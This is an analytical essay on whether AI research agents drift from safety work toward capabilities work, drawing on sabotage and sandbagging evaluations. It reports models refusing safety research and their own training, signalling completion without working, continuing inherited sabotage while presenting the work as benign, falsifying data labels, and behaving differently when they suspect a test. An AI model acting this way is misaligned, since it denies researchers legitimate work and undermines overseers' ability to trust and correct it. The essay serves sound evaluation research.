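The choice of benchmark makes this mistake more or less likely. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many honesty tests measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. Their benchmark separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. An agent using such a test would gain less from improving a model's general capabilities. The laboratory could also require the agent to keep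 the original model and report the size of the decline, so that replacing it with a more capable model would not count as a solution.

Ability could still be part of a legitimate explanation. If stronger models stay honest longer, the agent might investigate whether they store the trained behaviour differently, then test that explanation while holding ability fixed.

### Reasons to doubt a general lean

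Developers train models to care about safety, and those values might counteract the pull toward work with easy feedback, much as two of the three coding agents in the earlier tests favoured privacy over utility. But protecting users' data is very different from choosing a safety project. Trained caution could even push an agent toward capabilities work, if it regards an experiment on deception as dangerous and improving the training recipe as harmless.

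A mandate can rule out capabilities work explicitly. It could reject methods that raise general ability by more than a set margin, or give credit only for the part of a safety gain that ability does not explain:

$$\text{credited gain} = \Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the change in the safety score, $\Delta C$ is the change in general ability, and $\beta$ is the safety gain that usually accompanies one unit of ability. Estimating $\beta$ would take many models, because the small-sample correlations were unstable. A strict cap on ability gains could also exclude a good safety method that improved ability as a side effect. Chen and colleagues' rule for their alignment agents ruled out large losses of ability but did not cap gains.

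Some safety problems also have clear measures, as the ten failures in that study show. If agents follow clear feedback, they may prefer a measurable safety problem to a vague capabilities question, which would make safety research narrower. The drift toward capabilities would then depend on which problems the laboratory had made easy to measure. The concern remains, because many central safety questions are still hard to measure. In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the post's author calls it "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

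If an agent's safety research did drift toward capabilities work, a supervisor might not notice. Bowkis and colleagues list tasks that human judgment is systematically bad at checking, and one of them is steering a body of research, including allocating resources between directions.

### The nearest experiments

Searches found no experiment in which agents with an open mandate divided their effort between safety and capabilities work, though one may exist. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, some guided only by a description of the area. None of the areas was safety research, so the agents never had to choose between safety and capabilities work.

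In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let agents choose their own questions, and the topics varied with small changes to the instructions. Four of GPT-6.1-Sol's 15 candidate questions concerned AI behaviour or research practice when the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, and none did when they named researchers and practitioners in computer science. A later version dropped the restriction to computer science and suggested societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates followed the suggestion. Other parts of the instructions also changed, and Fujimura presents these results as observations from single runs, not controlled comparisons.

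One run suggests another route to capabilities work. Seven of its 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, topics that resemble the limits its instructions had set. A safety agent that keeps running out of computing time might similarly turn to reducing the computing time that training needs, which would be capabilities work even though no score had rewarded it.

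### An experiment on how agents divide their effort

A direct test would give many agents the same small open model, the same budget and freedom to choose their projects. Half would have a mandate to make models safer and half to make them more capable. The experimenters would measure the share of its budget that each group spent on the other group's goal. If the safety group spent 35% on capabilities and the capabilities group spent 10% on safety, the earlier decomposition would give a general looseness of 22.5 points and a preference for capabilities of 12.5 points. The experimenters would use several wordings of each mandate to guard against the sensitivity to wording that Fujimura observed.

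To make both kinds of work equally feasible, the experimenters would first have other agents work on assigned projects of each kind, then keep pairs with similar costs and rates of success. They would also match the feedback, so that scores arrived equally fast and with equal noise. Some groups would then get clearer feedback on one side, which would help separate the possible causes:

| Feedback | Agents that follow clear feedback | Agents with a trained lean toward capabilities | Agents with strong safety values |
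|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No lean | Toward capabilities | Toward safety |
| Clearer for capabilities | Toward capabilities | Toward capabilities | Toward safety |
| Clearer for safety | Toward safety | Toward capabilities | Toward safety |

Real agents would probably show a mixture of these patterns.

Raters would classify the projects without knowing the mandate or seeing titles and stated motives. They would ask whether a project's success would improve a safety property if general ability stayed the same. They would also need a category for mixed work, such as the project in which one of Fujimura's agents studied coding tools that silently apply an edit in the wrong place, which could reasonably count as safety or capabilities work. Where a project produced a trained model, the experimenters could also measure how its ability and safety changed and compare the results with the raters'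 labels.

The experiment would be expensive. If the share of off-mandate work had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs, detecting a preference of 10 points with 80% power would take about 36 independent runs per mandate in each feedback condition. Collecting only the agents' initial plans would cost much less but would miss any agent that planned a safety project and then moved to capabilities work after its first ambiguous result.

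## What sabotage and sandbagging evaluations can show about direction

An agent given the honesty project may return a weak study, with a small sample, a convenient benchmark and a conclusion that honesty training mostly holds up. The agent may have been unable to do better, may have drifted toward easier or more agreeable work without planning to, or may have weakened the study on purpose. Evaluations of research sabotage and sandbagging look for deliberate failure. They also bear on directional bias because they have agents do safety research specifically, although most of that research is simulated and the agents do not choose the project.

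### Inability, an unintended lean and intent

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes several reasons why a laboratory might not get research at the level of top human experts from an AI. The AI may be incapable of it. If the AI is capable, one possible reason is evaluation failure, meaning that people cannot judge the work well enough to train or select for quality. The AI may then play to its reviewers' biases, cheat on the test, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. The other main possibility is scheming, in which the AI undermines the research as part of a strategy to gain power. It could sabotage its own work or withhold good work that it could have done.

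Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, and argue that agents without such an objective could still produce a badly misleading body of safety research. One reason they give is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining mistakes can look as if someone had chosen them to escape notice.

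Review can also give errors a direction. In a hypothetical example, an agent working on the honesty project makes 50 errors that overstate how durable honesty training is and 50 that understate it. Its reviewers recheck disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, so they catch 80% of the understatements but only 20% of the overstatements. That leaves 10 understatements and 40 overstatements, although the agent's own errors were balanced. If the developer trains the next agent on the reviewed work, that agent may learn the bias toward overstatement without any intent to mislead.

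The three explanations (ability, lean and intent) need different tests. To test ability, an evaluator gives the agent the best possible conditions, including clear instructions, plenty of time and worked examples. To test for a lean, the evaluator averages the results of many ordinary runs, ideally with the assigned goal reversed in half of them. Intent concerns the reason for the behaviour, so the evaluator has to change what the agent believes about the task, such as what the work is for, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

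Intent also affects how much checking the work needs. Carlsmith draws an analogy to code review, which may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss the ones the employee has hidden. Sciences such as physics and biology have a good record of correcting mistakes, but they have seldom faced much active sabotage.

### Four factors in a simulated AI company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published two studies of whether models sabotage safety research. The earlier one, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a written scenario, playing the user and simulating the output of the assistant's tools. It could rewind the conversation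 and try again if the assistant refused or suspected a test.

The researchers built each scenario by choosing a setting for four factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | A safety-related aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing without good reason, or a general aim, such as better mathematics |
| Research activity | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments, or choosing monitors for a model's traffic |
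| Replacement threat | The research changes the assistant's own model, or a different one |
| Autonomy | The assistant completes the task alone, or helps a user interactively |

In every scenario, the assistant could do the task badly, which would generally leave the model under study less changed, unchanged, or closer to the assistant's own values. A saboteur and an agent with a trained preference for those values would therefore push the project in the same direction, so direction alone cannot distinguish them.

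Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged a small share of runs, but people checked a subset of these and judged every run they checked to be a false alarm. In most of them, the tested model had done something suboptimal and given a reasonable justification for it. The researchers' best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

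Those false alarms are among the most interesting cases for a study of directional bias. An assistant that picks a weaker monitor for a plausible reason has not sabotaged anything. But if assistants keep finding plausible reasons to pick weaker monitors, they have a directional bias that a sabotage rate of zero would not reveal.

### Refusals that point in one direction

Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5, showed an open directional bias in what they refused. They frequently refused to help, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The research motivation had the largest effect, and the first two models refused safety-related aims far more often than general ones. They objected, for example, that a model's self-preservation was valid in some circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate. They also objected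 to taking part in their own training and making broad changes to production models without human approval. In some of those cases they offered recommendations but would not make the changes themselves.

Self-protection in the narrow sense does not explain the pattern well. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate, although an assistant could still suspect that the other model would replace it.

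Refusals can change the direction of a research programme even if every refusing agent is honest about its reasons. Suppose a laboratory hands out 100 projects, half of them on making models less autonomous. If agents refuse 40% of those and 4% of the rest, they complete 30 autonomy projects and 48 others. Autonomy projects then make up 38% of the completed work instead of the intended 50%.

A supervisor can see these refusals and reassign the projects. But an agent that designs its own project can leave an unwelcome experiment out of the plan, as in the honesty project, so refusal tests give only indirect evidence of what it would omit.

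In the autonomous scenarios, the assistant had a tool for signalling that it had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task, though automatic reminders to continue sometimes led them to do the work after two or three rounds. A laboratory that counted completion signals would have recorded some of these refusals as finished projects.

Souly and colleagues also report two anecdotes of models refusing to help with their actual safety research. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text describing the study's scenarios on the grounds that this would assist research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. In another project, it refused to edit transcripts to make models report that they were in real use when they were being tested, but complied after a researcher explained in writing why the research mattered. Opus 4.5 refused the same request even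 with the explanation.

The refusals are limited evidence about safety research in general. The researchers chose the safety-related aims after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 reacted, which probably exaggerates the contrast with the other two models. The model running the scenarios was also told to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it turned a mathematics project into one that taught models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice. Without the pressure to find misalignment, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

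The aims also covered an unusual part of the field. A model that objects to suppressing whistle-blowing may be willing to study why honesty training wears off. To apply the reversal test, researchers could ask some agents to make a model less ready to report wrongdoing and others to make it more ready. Agents that refuse both requests object to altering a model's values, while agents that refuse only the first request prefer models with more autonomy.

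### Newer models and sabotage already under way

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models: Mythos Preview, a preview of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. They used 297 scenarios, according to UK AISI's summary of the same title. The earlier paper gives no total. The scenarios varied in research motivation, method and replacement threat, and the models had to complete every task without human help.

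None of the four models sabotaged research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, although all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. The directional bias that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 showed through refusals therefore did not persist as refusals in the newer models. A laboratory that had reserved projects on model autonomy for human researchers would have had reason to test the newer models before continuing.

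A model that refuses less often may still have the preference that led it to refuse. Training that discourages refusals might leave a model willing to start the work but less thorough in finishing it. Partial completion could be a sign of this, or the tasks could have been long and difficult. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would compare how often each model stops early on safety tasks and on equally demanding general tasks.

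A second experiment tested whether models continue sabotage that has already begun. A separate model wrote realistic histories in which an agent reasoned about undermining safety research and started to do so. The researchers cut these histories off at various points and presented them to the tested models as the models' own earlier work. Each model could either expose and correct the sabotage or continue it.

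| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

An experiment would need about 460 cases per model to detect the difference between 7% and 3%, and about 5,300 to detect the difference between 4% and 3%, assuming independent cases and the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power.

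UK AISI describes these results as less direct evidence than the unprompted test, since agents in real use may never inherit such a history. They could if one model took over another's project. But the experiments on inherited drift showed that models also continue harmless patterns from earlier work, so a model that continues sabotage might never start it.

Two additional groups would show whether the continued sabotage is directed against safety in particular. One group would receive histories in which the earlier agent made the same errors by mistake, with no talk of sabotage. If models left those errors in place just as often, they would probably be failing to notice or correct bad work. The other group would receive histories of sabotage against capabilities research. A model that continued sabotage against safety and capabilities research equally often, at 7%, would have a problem with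 inherited sabotage but no particular bias against safety.

Mythos Preview's reasoning looks more like evidence of intent. In 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage, or about 4.6% of all its continuation tests, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8% of the cases where they continued the sabotage. UK AISI does not know the cause. The models seldom recognised that another model had written the history, so Mythos Preview probably wasn't just playing along with a scenario it knew was fictional. It may still have been imitating the reasoning in that history. In that case, the deception would have real effects but wouldn't show that the model had brought a hostile goal to the task.

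### What evaluation awareness does to the results

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

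UK AISI researchers also asked models directly to distinguish simulated work from transcripts of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To see what made the simulation recognisable, they ran summaries of real tasks through it. The best model identified the simulated versions of these ordinary tasks only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often citing their high stakes and sensitive subjects. *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the improved simulation had mostly removed the clues in the environment but not those in the task itself.

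A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model sabotages a fraction $s$ of projects when it does not suspect a test, never does so when it does, and suspects a test in a fraction $w$ of the evaluation runs, the evaluation will measure

$$s(1-w)$$

The measured rate is 83% of the true rate if $w = 0.17$, but only 1% if $w = 0.99$, and $w$ could lie anywhere between how often a model mentions a test and how often it could recognise one. All four models in the newer study could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. Opus 4.7, the only one that never continued sabotage, also showed notably elevated awareness of being tested without prompting, which makes its 0% rate less reassuring.

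A model that is aware of being tested may suspect a trick and decline work it would otherwise do, so the same evaluation could understate sabotage and overstate refusals.

Suspicion of being tested also complicates comparisons between safety and general research. Models in the earlier study mentioned testing less often in the general scenarios than in the safety ones. If an agent works harder when it suspects a test, it will put extra effort into the safety tasks, and a bias against safety research will look smaller than it is.

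The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra and very few refusals. But in separate tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI's alignment researchers have also found that some capabilities training made o3 and later models reason more about how a task is graded or supervised.

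### A test for selective underperformance

An agent that sandbags on safety research would do worse on safety tasks than its ability on other work would predict. To test for this, evaluators can match safety tasks with general research tasks that take about as long and need similar skills. In an invented example, an agent scores 60 on the safety tasks and 75 on the general ones. A comparison group, perhaps several other models or some human researchers, averages 65 and 78 on the same tasks.

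| | Safety tasks | General tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60 | 75 | −15 |
| Comparison group | 65 | 78 | −13 |

The agent's low safety score looks suspicious, but the comparison group also does worse on safety. Subtracting the group's gap from the agent's leaves the part that neither the agent's general ability nor the difficulty of the safety tasks explains:

$$(60-75)-(65-78) = -15-(-13) = -2$$

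The unexplained shortfall of 2 points is well within the noise in an evaluation of ordinary size. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 and each of the four averages covers 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the shortfall is 4 points. Reliably detecting a shortfall this small would take more than 3,000 tasks for each average. Using the same tasks for the agent and the comparison group should reduce the noise somewhat, because tasks that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

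The result also depends on the scale. The comparison group's safety score is five sixths of its general score. Applying the same proportion to the agent gives an expected safety score of 62.5 and a shortfall of 2.5 points. The choice of scale is unimportant here, but it could matter if the agent's general ability were far above or below the group's.

Suppose the agent had scored 42 on the safety tasks instead of 60. The shortfall would be 20 points, or five standard errors. Chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, but inability would. Alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from, as Carlsmith notes, so a model's training may have prepared it much better for general research. The safety tasks might also be more open-ended, in which case an agent that retreats early from hard questions would lose more points on them. Trained caution could make the agent skip an experiment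 with deceptive models. The comparison group may also be biased, since human safety researchers would probably put more effort into the safety tasks than into the general ones.

Changing the tasks would help to narrow this down.

| Change | If the agent lacks the ability | If it has an unintended lean | If it is holding back on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time and worked examples | Score rises | Little change | Little change |
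| The same work with no mention of safety | No change | Score rises if the lean depends on the topic | Score rises |
| An instruction that names the neglected work | Little change | Score rises | Could go either way |

Redescribing the same task is the most useful of these changes because the ability required stays the same. For example, an agent could be asked to check the same labelled answers for an honesty experiment and for a customer-service product. If it did noticeably worse on the honesty version, lack of skill could not be the reason. But even this result would not establish intent, because an agent trained to be cautious might react to the word "deception" in the same way as one with a deliberate plan. Also, a bias toward familiar methods might not depend on the topic, and then the agent would do equally badly under both descriptions and look incompetent.

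OpenAI says that if a model does poorly on safety research, its actions alone may not show conclusively whether it underperformed on purpose or lacked the ability. Monitoring its written reasoning can help, because a model may state that it is holding back.

One of Apollo's tests gives better evidence of intent than a low score can. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the explanation almost certainly had an effect, and Astra evidently could have labelled the data correctly. In some follow-up questions, it also repeated false claims to a person or withheld corrections. This is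 deception about the work, but Astra could as easily have been trying to finish a tedious task as to influence the research. Whether the false labels consistently favoured one conclusion would be better evidence of direction than their number.

### What a zero sabotage rate leaves open

Finding no cases of sabotage does not rule out a low rate of it. If a model attempted each of UK AISI's 297 scenarios once and the attempts were independent, finding no sabotage would rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.17%, the same as Astra's rate of false labels, about 60% of such evaluations would find no sabotage. The real uncertainty is greater because the scenarios share components and because, as UK AISI points out, a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success.

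The calculation also assumes that evaluators recognise sabotage when they see it. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune their grading model because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) created such cases by training three models to sabotage Anthropic openly, then had a person and an automated auditing agent examine them alongside two benign models. The audit identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the benign ones. However, open sabotage is the easiest kind to find, and three successes out of three are still compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%.

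Even a perfect sabotage detector could miss a strong directional bias, such as fifty agents all choosing the same convenient benchmark in good faith. To check whether their methods detect such a bias, researchers could train a model to prefer familiar benchmarks, without instructing it to harm the research, and give it to auditors alongside an ordinary model.

UK AISI's scenarios also specify the purpose of the research and the kind of work the assistant should do, so they cannot show whether an agent would avoid a whole line of safety research if it could choose what to work on.

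Researchers could still learn something about direction from sabotage evaluations if raters recorded which way each suboptimal choice pushed the result, as well as whether it was deliberate. Suppose 30 of 40 such choices left the model under study less changed than the task required. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, because if both directions were equally likely, 30 or more choices would go that way only about 0.1% of the time. But careless or incomplete work also tends to leave a model less changed. To separate carelessness from a preference for autonomy, raters would also need runs with the opposite assignment, in which agents had to make a model more inclined to preserve itself or report wrongdoing.
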